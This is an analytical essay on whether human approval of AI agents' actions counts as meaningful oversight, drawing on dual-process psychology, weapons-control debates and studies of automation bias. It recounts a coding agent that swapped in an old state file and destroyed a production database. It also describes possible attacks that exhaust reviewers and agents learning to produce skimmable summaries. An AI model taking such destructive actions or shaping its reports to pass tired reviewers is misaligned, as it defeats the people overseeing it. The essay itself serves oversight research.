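# Dual-process psychology and what counts as meaningful human review of AI actions

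## Two kinds of thinking, and what it means to approve an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It runs commands, edits files and operates other software with little direction between steps. Many agents ask a person, the reviewer, for permission before some of these steps. This request is called an approval prompt. Companies and governance frameworks treat the reviewer's answer as human oversight, which assumes that someone who approves an action has thought about it. Dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories about intuitive judgement and effortful reasoning, addresses when people think a matter through.

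### A cleanup command

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to delete the temporary files from a round of tests. The agent finds a cleanup script in the project and asks to run it. The approval prompt shows only the command, `python3 scripts/cleanup.py`. The script deletes the temporary files, but it also connects to the database named in the project's settings and deletes rows that match a pattern for test data. On this machine, that is the live database, and some of the matching rows belong to customers. The developer reads the command, recognises it as a cleanup and approves it.

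The screen leaves out nearly everything that matters: the contents of the script, the database it will reach, the number of rows, whether a backup exists, and whether a narrower command would do the job. This is a common defect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found uninformative prompts among the causes in 31 of them. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that proposes `make clean && make` in two projects. The text on the screen is the same in both, but a separate file in each project determines what "clean" does. In one project the command deletes files that the next build will recreate, and in the other it deletes the source code and its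 history.

In February 2026, an ordinary cleanup task led to a real loss. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove duplicate cloud resources, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his newsletter, alexeyondata. The agent said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, a command that removes everything listed in a state file, because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev found that logical and let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had swapped in an older state file, which described his live course platform. The command erased a database with two and a half years of students' work, and Amazon's cloud service took a day to restore it. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's account mentions no approval prompt for the `destroy` command, but he had read the agent's reason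 and could have stopped it, so he was in roughly the same position as the developer with the cleanup script.

Fewer prompts of this kind now reach people. Since August 2026, Claude Code has started new sessions on individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The post's example of level 7 harm, on a scale that runs to 10, is deleting rows from a production (live) database. So even a company moving away from routine prompts wants a human to review actions like the cleanup command.

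*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms have converged on a design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. People take the developer's click as evidence that somebody weighed the action and accepted it. The click also shifts responsibility to the user. In August 2026, Anthropic's security documentation made users responsible for checking that proposed commands were safe before approving them. Approval can also give a command broad access to the user's files. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has turned on further restrictions.

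The record shows only that someone chose "approve", not whether the developer meant to allow this one command or the whole approach behind it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the approvals may reflect tiredness.

### Intuitive and deliberate thinking

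The psychologist Shane Frederick's 2005 Cognitive Reflection Test popularized a small arithmetic problem that illustrates the psychology. Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 in total, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

Most people immediately think of "ten cents." But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Let *x* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or five cents. Almost any adult can do this arithmetic, and most people who get the answer wrong didn't check a number that already felt right.

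The first answer comes from intuitive thinking and the check from deliberate thinking. These are also called Type 1 and Type 2, or System 1 and System 2. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, two psychologists who helped build the theory, have dropped the "System" labels because those labels wrongly suggest that each kind of thinking has a single location in the brain. Their 2013 paper, *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, also separates the features that define each kind from those that merely tend to accompany it.

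| | Intuitive thinking (Type 1) | Deliberate thinking (Type 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defining features | Autonomous; makes little demand on working memory | Loads working memory; supports hypothetical thinking |
| Common correlates | Fast, nonconscious, prone to bias | Slow, conscious, more often correct |

"Autonomous" means that the process runs whenever its trigger appears, without anyone deciding to start it. Working memory is the limited capacity with which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Hypothetical thinking means working out what would follow if something were true, while keeping that supposition separate from what one believes. Stanovich calls this separation "cognitive decoupling". Someone does this when they think "suppose the ball did cost ten cents" and work out that the total would be $1.20. A developer also does it when they think "suppose these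 settings point to the live database".

Speed correlates with the type of thinking but doesn't define it. Deliberate thinking can be quick and casual as well as slow and careful, and Evans lists as a fallacy about the theory the belief that fast thinking must be intuitive. A long pause is also weak evidence of deliberation, since the developer may have spent it reading e-mail.

Accuracy, too, is only correlated with the kind of thinking. Intuitive thinking includes rules that people have practised until they apply them automatically, so a database administrator may correctly judge at a glance that a command is dangerous. Deliberate thinking can go wrong, for instance when people search mainly for reasons to support what they already believe. In Evans and Stanovich's account, how far to trust an intuition depends on the setting. They call an environment benign if it offers useful cues that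 people have practised reading and nobody exploits their reliance on those cues. They call it hostile if such cues are missing, or if others arrange them to their own advantage, as advertisers do.

Approval prompts can be of either sort. A request to list the files in a folder is as harmless as it looks. The cleanup script looks equally harmless, but a reviewer can't tell from its appearance whether it is. Attackers could make this problem worse. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

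### When deliberation happens

Evans and Stanovich favour a default-interventionist model of how the two kinds of thinking interact. An intuitive answer comes first, and the person may then deliberate and either keep it or replace it. Some other theorists hold that both kinds run in parallel from the start and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the quick answer would then always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too scarce for people to use it on everything. On their model, a person can give what looks like a considered yes to an approval prompt without deliberating at all.

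Part of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises. In three experiments published by Evans and colleagues in 1983, participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Later researchers put people under time pressure or gave them a second task that filled their working memory. Belief then had more influence on the answers, and logical accuracy fell, as one would expect if the pressure suppressed deliberation and left the default in place. If the pressure had only made the task harder, the answers should have drifted towards guesswork. Critics reply that a single kind of process, weighing conflicting rules, could produce the same results.

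Evans and Stanovich say that people deliberate, committing working memory to a problem, only when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine. They say deliberation also depends on how right a first answer feels. People who are confident in their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

The model suggests that the developer is unlikely to think carefully about the cleanup command. The line is short and familiar, so it seems neither difficult nor new, and the developer has less motivation to examine it because they want the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The developer is likely to answer an easy question (does this look like the cleanup I asked for?) instead of a hard one (what will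 this do to the data that this machine can reach?), which Evans and Stanovich call attribute substitution.

Grigorev's account fits the pattern, though it is only one man's recollection. When the agent began to create a long list of cloud resources that should already have existed, he thought it looked odd, stopped it and asked why. The later `destroy` command came with a sensible reason and looked like more of the same cleanup, and he let it run.

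### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Aviation Today (2000) describes an early experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Those with an automated aid had a much lower response rate than those with only their instruments. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which separates two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when the developer runs the script because the agent proposed it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the developer assumes that the agent would have displayed a warning if the script touched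 live data.

Automation bias can come from deliberate as well as intuitive thinking. For example, a developer might reason carefully that checking is a waste of effort because the agent has been right two hundred times. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention the central role in automation bias, and reports the bias in experts as well as novices.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval prompts as their number grows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for what happens to people who click "approve" all day, and the company now reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Zhong and colleagues trace the phrase to the computer-security literature, where researchers had found that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. There are signs of the same decline in reviews of finished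 code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more and put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell.

Approval fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. Approval fatigue depends on the number of prompts, so fewer prompts should reduce it, but automation bias can affect even the first prompt of the day.

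### Conditions on the mind, the circumstances and the result

Anyone setting a standard for approvals has to decide whether it will contain necessary conditions, sufficient conditions, or both. An approval must meet every necessary condition, or minimum condition, to count as oversight, whatever other conditions it meets. A sufficient condition is enough on its own to make an approval count as oversight.

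If the developer thinks hard for five minutes about the command `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` but cannot open the script, that deliberation cannot reveal that rows will be deleted, just as nobody could distinguish Wu and colleagues' two projects by reading the command. Deliberation is therefore not sufficient for meaningful review. It may still be necessary, though the administrator who spots the danger at a glance gives some reason for doubt. Access to the script seems more likely to be necessary for most reviewers, but it is not sufficient either, because the developer can approve the command without opening the file.

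Conditions also differ in whether they concern the reviewer's mind, the circumstances of the review, or its result. A requirement on the reviewer's mind might be that the developer considered what would happen if the script reached the live database. An auditor would have to infer this from behaviour. A requirement on the circumstances might be that the prompt lists the affected tables, that the developer has time to read the list, and that refusing is a real option. An auditor can check all of this before anyone clicks. A requirement on the result would concern the catch rate, the share of wrong or harmful proposals that a reviewer stops. Measuring it takes many prompts, some with known errors, because an auditor can learn almost nothing about it from a single click. The auditor also needs to know how often the reviewer refuses harmless proposals, since a developer who refuses everything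 catches every harmful command but gets no work done. In their tests of automated approvers, Wu and colleagues account for this in one benchmark by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

### The question and four answers to it

How much time, what information and which alternatives does a reviewer need before an approval counts as real oversight of an AI agent? There are four competing positions on this question and on whether research on intuitive and deliberate thinking can answer it.

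- Only deliberate review counts. Mitchell and colleagues speak for this view when they call slow, deliberative thinking necessary for the critical analysis that oversight demands.
- The theory of two kinds of thinking is too weak to carry a standard, because psychologists still dispute whether the two kinds are distinct and how anyone could tell which of them produced a given answer.
- Review should be defined by the reviewer's powers and circumstances: what the person can see, how much time there is, and whether a refusal stops the action.
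- Review should be judged by the errors it catches, whatever went on in the reviewer's head.

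## The case that only deliberate review counts as human control

Before software companies faced the problem with AI agents, diplomats and lawyers had to consider whether a person has decided on an attack when a computer picks the target and an officer presses a button to confirm it. States have debated such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and much of the debate is about the phrase "meaningful human control". Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, lists the usual requirements, including an informed decision, adequate information about the target and its surroundings, trained operators and the chance to intervene in time. She adds that it is not clear what these would involve in a particular case.

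In *Staying in the loop* (2016), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, called research on human decisions a foundation for the type of control that weapons require. Two years later, his *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* set out the whole argument in a few pages for the delegates in Geneva. It remains the fullest attempt to derive a list of conditions for human control from dual-process theory.

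### Sharkey's argument

Sharkey calls the two kinds of thinking automatic and deliberative, and equates them with System 1 and System 2 in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Like Evans and Stanovich, he holds that deliberation can override a first intuitive answer, and he stresses how easily stress or pressure to decide quickly gets in the way. From Kahneman he takes four properties of intuitive thinking that make it a poor basis for choosing targets:

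- It suppresses doubt. Someone who sees what might be a legitimate target feels certain that it is one, and looks for no other reading.
- It supplies causes and intentions. An observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and takes them for fighters loading rifles.
- It favours belief. People tend to accept a target that a computer suggests, which is automation bias, and then to notice whatever confirms it.
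- It ignores missing evidence. A man firing a rifle looks hostile, though a quick look around might reveal the wolf that is hunting his goats.

All four could mislead the developer who approves the cleanup command. The command does not name a database, but the developer feels no doubt about which one it will affect. The developer readily assumes that the agent is tidying up after the tests, and treats the fact that the agent proposed the command as a reason to approve it. Nothing on the screen reminds the developer that there is no backup.

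Sharkey next describes five levels, each a different way to divide a decision between a person and a program. They are adapted from research on how people supervise machines. He had presented the same levels at a meeting of the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), includes his summary, but he later changed his verdict on Level 3.

| Level | Division of the decision | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
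| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in a suitable setting | The ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable in a suitable setting | Could be acceptable if the person deliberates on the targets |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | Could be acceptable with adequate time | Unacceptable |
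| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey accepts choosing from a list of targets only if the operator assesses whether each one is permissible. He is wary of ranked lists because a hurried operator may take the top item. He rejects approval-only control (Level 3), arguing that operators come to trust the computer's answer and stop looking for information against it. He thinks giving operators only a short time to veto an attack makes this worse. It also lets the attack go ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the legal presumption in favour of protecting civilians.

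His example of a rushed veto is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that the operators had ten seconds to overrule the computer. She also describes confusing, often incorrect displays and operators who lacked training, so we can't tell from this case how much difference more time to veto would have made.

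Sharkey ends with five necessary conditions. A commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to perceive and react to changes since the planning of the attack;
3. have "active cognitive participation in the attack";
4. have sufficient time to deliberate on the targets, the need for the attack and its likely side effects;
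5. have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

He does not pair these requirements with the four properties, but the links are fairly easy to reconstruct. Full awareness counters the neglect of missing evidence, since an officer who looks around sees the wolf. Active participation counters the readiness to believe a suggestion and to settle for the first story that fits. Sufficient time counters the suppression of doubt, because people need time to think of a second explanation. The requirements to notice changes and to be able to abort have little to do with psychology. Even someone who never thought intuitively would need both, because situations change after planning.

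The conditions cover time and information but not alternatives. Alternatives appear only in the levels, where Sharkey prefers an operator who chooses from a list to one who can only approve or refuse.

The five conditions repeat Sharkey's description of Level 1 almost word for word, so he has turned his ideal into a minimum. None of them prevents a computer from proposing the target first. An officer who knew the area well, had an hour to think and used it, and could call off the attack would meet all five while approving a target that a program had selected. To reject approval-only control altogether, Sharkey also needs the factual claim that people who receive a single suggestion will not examine it properly even when they have time. He did not make that claim in 2014, when he thought adequate time might be enough. In 2018 he supported it with an experiment from the early 2000s.

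### The missile experiment

Sharkey cites a 2006 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings, which mentions the work only in passing. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, which she wrote with Stephanie Guerlain, also an engineer, gives a full account. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and a single strike could involve up to 128 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain wanted to know whether the computer should recommend which missile to divert to a newly discovered target.

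The researchers trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave each student two problems on paper. A printed grid showed the missiles, the targets and the time left to redirect each missile, and the student circled one. In one problem, shaded circles on the grid also ranked three candidate missiles by how well they fitted the target. For half of the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because its formula could not take into account intelligence that the students had.

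Students decided faster with the recommendations than without them (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001), and their speed did not differ detectably between right and wrong recommendations. Their accuracy showed no detectable difference with and without recommendations (p = .222), but when they had recommendations, they made more mistakes if the recommendation was wrong than if it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype should display every missile able to reach the target and recommend none.

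The students behind this result picked from a ranked list and did not approve or reject anything, although Sharkey describes it as a loss of accuracy under approval-only control. Picking from a list is Level 2 on his scale, the arrangement he thinks could be acceptable. The p-value of .024 comes from comparing wrong recommendations with right ones, when the useful comparison would be with no recommendation. The students with a wrong recommendation also had extra intelligence to weigh, which may have made their problem harder regardless of the recommendation. The two groups seem to have been made up of different students, but Cummings and Guerlain used a statistical test meant for paired answers. They themselves say that the result does not establish cause and effect.

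Other work that Cummings and Guerlain cite would have supported Sharkey better. In a study of icing in flight, pilots with accurate computer advice did better than pilots without any, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. Cummings also cites a simulator experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed wrong automated directions that they could have checked. But when the same psychologists later told participants that they would have to justify their strategies and results, the participants followed bad advice less often and missed fewer problems that the machine had not flagged. Automation bias therefore depends on more than who proposes and who approves. Evidence from soldiers is still scarce, and Samotin (2026), of the United States Military Academy, writes that researchers have limited knowledge of how militaries actually interact with AI.

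### From targets to commands

In an approval prompt, the agent selects an action and the developer must approve it, a form of control that Sharkey calls unacceptable. Taken literally, his judgment would rule out every such prompt, including a request to list the files in a folder. Claude Code's auto mode would rank at or near the bottom of his scale, since it runs most actions without asking anyone.

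But some of Sharkey's reasons apply only to war. In 2014 he argued that an experienced commander must deliberate to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Listing files requires no such judgement. He also allowed exceptions among weapons, writing in the same summary that automatic defences against incoming shells and missiles may be acceptable because they repeat a small set of actions in predictable surroundings, pose little risk to civilians and have people watching them constantly.

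Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, build on exceptions of this kind. They adopt Sharkey's five levels almost unchanged, and agree that approval-only control protects too little against automation bias to serve as a general policy. By default, they want a person to select the target, either unaided or from a list. But they would let states agree on exceptions, which could include approval-only control where people have already made the core decision, as in a planned attack, or where the surroundings are fully structured, as on the high seas. The person approving then only has to check whether anything has changed since the planning.

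Their reasoning transfers to software better than Sharkey's blanket verdict does. A developer who has written out the exact files to delete, in a disposable copy of the project, has already made the decision, and the prompt is a last check that nothing has changed. The prompt for the cleanup script looks the same, but the script also deletes rows from the live database, and the developer decided only to remove some temporary files. If the developer approves the script, that approval is the only human decision about the rows, and Sharkey's worries apply in full.

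### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply the deliberative view to AI agents in a position paper for developers and the organisations that use their products. They argue that somebody has to judge an agent's steps while it works, because agents can make costly or irreversible mistakes, testing beforehand can't cover every sequence of actions, and checking the final output misses some errors. At each decision, the reviewer must know the subject, follow a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate what the next action might cause. They conclude that this takes slow, deliberate thinking, and that current interfaces do not support it.

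Mitchell and colleagues then argue that agents push people towards intuitive thinking, because approval becomes routine and people do not easily switch to deliberation mid-task. They cite research on experienced developers who took a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who took either shortcut would approve the cleanup script, since the agent's stated plan was to delete temporary files.

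Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect that people who review agents' work instead of doing it themselves will likewise lose both the skill to judge it and their sense of what is going on. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

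The evidence for this decline is uneven. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, from developers' accounts of their own boredom, and from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot, where one study found reduced brain connectivity. The code reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* put in less effort over time, but people can do that without losing any ability. A direct test would follow agent supervisors for months and measure whether they become worse at spotting errors when they try. Mitchell and colleagues cite no such test, and they describe the feedback loop only as potential.

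They sort their remedies into six groups:

- Strategic friction makes reviewers do some thinking before or during the agent's work. A developer might have to write down what the cleanup should delete before seeing the command, or choose among several commands. Cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept a suggestion, belong here.
- Decision design saves attention for the decisions that need it, by fixing in advance what the agent may do alone, presenting related actions as one batch and leaving mechanical checks to software.
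- Behavioral monitoring looks for signs of careless review, such as shrinking review times with a steady approval rate. It includes seeded errors, known mistakes that test whether the reviewer is still looking.
- Trainings and exercises keep skills alive, for instance through regular work without AI.
- Workload and scheduling covers breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts.
- Role design gives the job to people who have the expertise for it, rewards careful review, and keeps reviewers separate from those who gain from an approval.

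The friction remedies would move an approval prompt up Sharkey's scale. A developer who chooses among several commands is at Level 2, and one who first writes down what to delete is close to Level 1. Role design is harder to apply to present products, because the developer who reviews the cleanup also wants it finished and so gains from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

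One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect reviewing to be hard, but it doesn't show how much reviewers would improve with practice.

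Mitchell and colleagues argue that no interface can fully make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or unqualified. They think clearer explanations and fuller logs can help, and several of their own remedies are tools. But a reviewer needs skill and attention to use an explanation, and they expect agents to erode both. Explanations can also be wrong, or make people trust the agent more than they should.

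The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that rules require oversight now, and that training on human preferences would rely on the judgements of the same worn-out reviewers. This answers the claim that people can stop reviewing altogether, but not the case for handing routine checks to a second model and keeping people for high-stakes changes. Their own proposals for decision design favour a similar division, which Anthropic now recommends.

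### Whether poor intuition makes deliberation necessary

Sharkey argues from the failings of intuition to the need for deliberation, and that step is weaker than it looks. If people who approve intuitively are often wrong about some kind of action, then intuition alone is a poor safeguard for it. The review needs something more, but this could be a better display or an automatic block as well as harder thinking by the reviewer. Suppose the approval prompt for the cleanup script had read "deletes 1,200 customer rows from the live database, no backup found". The developer would probably have refused at a glance. Whoever designed the prompt would have done the hard thinking in advance, and the quick refusal would have protected the data just as well as a slow one. (Experienced reviewers may manage without such help, but that is a matter for experiments.)

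Mitchell and colleagues have the material for a stronger argument. They describe a reviewer who keeps the agent's plan and history in mind while imagining what its next action might do, which is deliberate thinking by Evans and Stanovich's definition. Where review consists of this, it requires deliberation by definition. But this argument covers fewer cases, because it applies only where reviewers must work out consequences that the screen doesn't display, and toolmakers can make such cases rarer by displaying more.

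Deliberate review can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control over weapons not only to prevent mistakes but also to ensure that someone is legally responsible and that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. Cummings similarly worries that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do. Her example is a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Staff could come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. On this view, a thoughtless approval is defective even if the target was legitimate. That seems to me the best reason to insist on deliberation before a killing, but it is a moral reason, and dual-process theory adds little to it. It also has far less force when the decision is about a folder of temporary files.

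Neither Sharkey nor Mitchell and colleagues say how much deliberation is enough. Sharkey asks for "sufficient" time and "full" awareness, which nobody has. Mitchell and colleagues say review times should grow as the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers should ask for more information as the stakes rise. These relative signs could help an employer notice a reviewer becoming less careful, but someone who had been careless from the first day would show no decline. Review time can also be a misleading measure of care. In the missile experiment, the students spent about as long on their decisions when the computer's recommendation was wrong as when it was right, so timing them would not have identified the bad decisions.

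## The case that dual-process theory cannot carry a standard

A rule that counts only deliberate approvals assumes that an auditor can recognise deliberation from the outside, that deliberation catches mistakes intuition would let through, and that someone can say what makes a reviewer start deliberating. Psychologists dispute all of this, and much of the dispute appears in one issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, Wim De Neys (2023), a psychologist at the French research agency CNRS, argued that the usual versions of dual-process theory rest on assumptions with little support. The journal printed his paper with 34 commentaries and his reply. De Neys wants to repair the theory, while some of the commentators want to abandon it.

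### Signs that come apart

In many popular accounts, intuitive thinking is fast, effortless, unconscious and unintended, and deliberate thinking is the opposite in all four respects. If that were right, an auditor could observe one feature and infer the others. For example, a reviewer who spent ninety seconds on a prompt would probably have been paying attention, making an effort and acting on purpose.

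The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul criticised dual-process theories in 2009 for grouping several features of thought into two types, and David Melnikoff and John Bargh did so again in 2018. In their commentary on De Neys, Melnikoff and Bargh write that nobody has tried to show that speed, effort and intention vary together closely enough to form a single dimension. They cite studies of fast but intentional processes, and of spontaneous processes that take effort.

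Typing can be unconscious yet intentional. A practised typist intends to write a word, but she isn't aware of choosing each finger movement and may be unable to say where the letters are on the keyboard. Approving a prompt can be similar. A developer who has pressed the same key two hundred times that day means to let the agent continue but barely notices the press. A standard would therefore have to specify whether it requires approval to be intentional or conscious.

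*The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and colleagues, 2018) replies that this criticism attacks a list of features that current theorists have dropped. It argues that a dual-process theory needs only one dichotomy, and that the other features need not align with it. Evans and Stanovich's own version, which is based on working memory, fits that description.

This may save the theory, but it doesn't help the auditor. A log of approvals contains times, clicks and perhaps a typed comment, but no measurement of working memory. To infer working memory use from the log, the auditor would need to know how closely the two are related when people review commands, and dual-process theory doesn't include that figure. (De Neys says in his reply to the commentators that he has no strict definition that separates intuitive from deliberate processing.) Researchers could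 in principle measure the relationship, so this gap shows only that the theory is incomplete as a basis for a standard.

### Right answers without deliberation

Suppose the auditor could tell which approvals were deliberate. Counting only those would make sense if intuition couldn't reach the right answer. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity. It means that when a tempting answer conflicts with a correct one, people can reach the correct one only by deliberating.

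The bat-and-ball problem is one standard illustration. Another is a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, but people often choose the large tray because nine red marbles look better than one.

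Exclusivity did have evidence behind it. People who solve such problems tend to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and deadlines often make correct answers rarer. But a slow correct answer doesn't reveal what the same person would have said at first. The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues published an experimental design in 2011 that does. It has since become the main test of exclusivity, and it works like this:

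1. The participant reads a problem and has to give the first answer that comes to mind.
2. To keep deliberation out of this first answer, the experimenter sets a short deadline, gives the participant something to memorise at the same time, or does both.
3. The same problem then appears again, with no deadline and nothing to memorise. The participant thinks for as long as they like and gives a final answer.
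4. The experimenter compares the two answers to see who changed their mind and in which direction.

If exclusivity holds, people who end up with the right answer should have started with the wrong one. De Neys reports that they were usually right the first time, though some did correct themselves at the second stage. He finds the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in choices about sharing money, where earlier theorists had also assigned one of the two options to deliberation.

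Deliberation still helps. De Neys cites a 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, one of the largest on reasoning bias, in which constraints on thinking lowered accuracy from 62% to 52% across a wide range of classic problems. Those ten points might be useful to a reviewer, but a rule that treated every unreflective answer as worthless would discard far more correct answers than deliberation added.

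A defender of exclusivity can object that the participants may have deliberated briefly before the deadline. De Neys answers that experimenters have tried shorter deadlines and heavier memory tasks, and that these typically made no difference. He admits that nobody can rule the objection out, because the theory sets no threshold of time or load at which deliberation begins. Whenever participants still answer correctly under a constraint, someone can say the constraint was too weak. A legal standard shouldn't rest on an assumption that no experiment could refute, even if the assumption is true.

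People who get these problems wrong often seem to sense that something is wrong. In a control version of the marble problem, the large tray holds 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and a higher proportion of them. Across many such tasks, people who give the tempting answer to the difficult version are slower and less confident than they are on the control version. This happens even under deadlines and memory load, although a few studies have failed to find it. Sharkey's claim that intuition suppresses doubt therefore looks too strong.

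De Neys thinks correct intuitions come mainly from practice. Most adults spent years on fractions at school, so the proportions of the marbles can prompt an answer without any calculation. He concedes that there is little direct evidence for this. He also accepts that exclusivity holds in areas where people have had no chance to practise and no answer comes to mind.

Simon Handley, Omid Ghasemi and Michal Bialek suggest in their commentary that quick answers may be right for the wrong reason. Their earlier experiments had seemed to show that people sense at once whether an argument is logically valid. But in the valid arguments, the wording of the conclusion also matched the wording of the premises. When the researchers wrote invalid arguments with the same match, the apparent feel for logic was just as strong. When matching and logic pointed to different answers, matching had more influence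 on people's intuitive answers, while logic had more on their deliberate ones. De Neys replies that practice should give people at least some grasp of the underlying principle, and that researchers will need experiments to find out how much.

Reviewers of commands could easily acquire shallow intuitions of this kind. Many developers flinch at a command that contains the word "delete" or "destroy", and they are often right to. But `python3 scripts/cleanup.py` could delete files without containing either word. A practised reviewer may do well without deliberating when dangerous commands contain a familiar cue. When the cue is missing or misleading, the experiments by Handley and his colleagues suggest that deliberation keeps its advantage.

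### Knowing when to think

Nobody can deliberate about everything, so something has to trigger deliberation. The traditional explanation is that the deliberate system monitors the intuitive one and intervenes when an intuitive answer conflicts with its own conclusion. De Neys points out that this is circular. A person can't notice that "ten cents" conflicts with the result of the algebra without having already done the algebra. Likewise, the developer can't notice a conflict between "harmless cleanup" and what the script will do to the live database without first working out what the script will do.

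Theorists have tried several ways of avoiding the circle, and De Neys finds fault with each.

| Proposed explanation | De Neys's objection |
| --- | --- |
| A light form of deliberation checks every intuitive answer | If light checking can find the conflict, the right answer never needed heavy deliberation; if it can't, it can't raise the alarm |
| A third process compares the intuitive and the deliberate answer | It has nothing to compare until deliberation has produced an answer |
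| Intuition and deliberation both run from the start | This wastes effort whenever intuition would do, and the quick answer has to wait for the slow one |
| People switch only when something outside prompts them or no intuitive answer comes | This is coherent, but it leaves out people who deliberate unprompted and find the correct answer |

His own solution is to give up exclusivity. If intuition can supply the correct answer as well as the tempting one, then the conflict can arise between two intuitions, and no deliberation has to happen first. He measures the resulting uncertainty as

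U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. The closer they are in strength, the greater the uncertainty. Once U passes a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Deliberation changes the strengths, for example by suppressing one of the intuitions, and it ends when U falls below the threshold again.

An example with invented numbers shows what this would mean for an approval prompt. The threshold is 0.5. The developer reads the cleanup command and has only one intuition, that this is routine, with a strength of 0.9. I₂ is therefore 0 and U is 0.1, so the developer approves without deliberating. If the prompt also had a line naming the production database, and that line provoked a sense of danger with a strength of 0.8, U would rise to 0.9 and the developer would stop to think. A more alarming line might raise the sense of danger to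 0.9 and lower the sense of routine to 0.2. U would then be 0.3, and the developer would refuse without deliberating.

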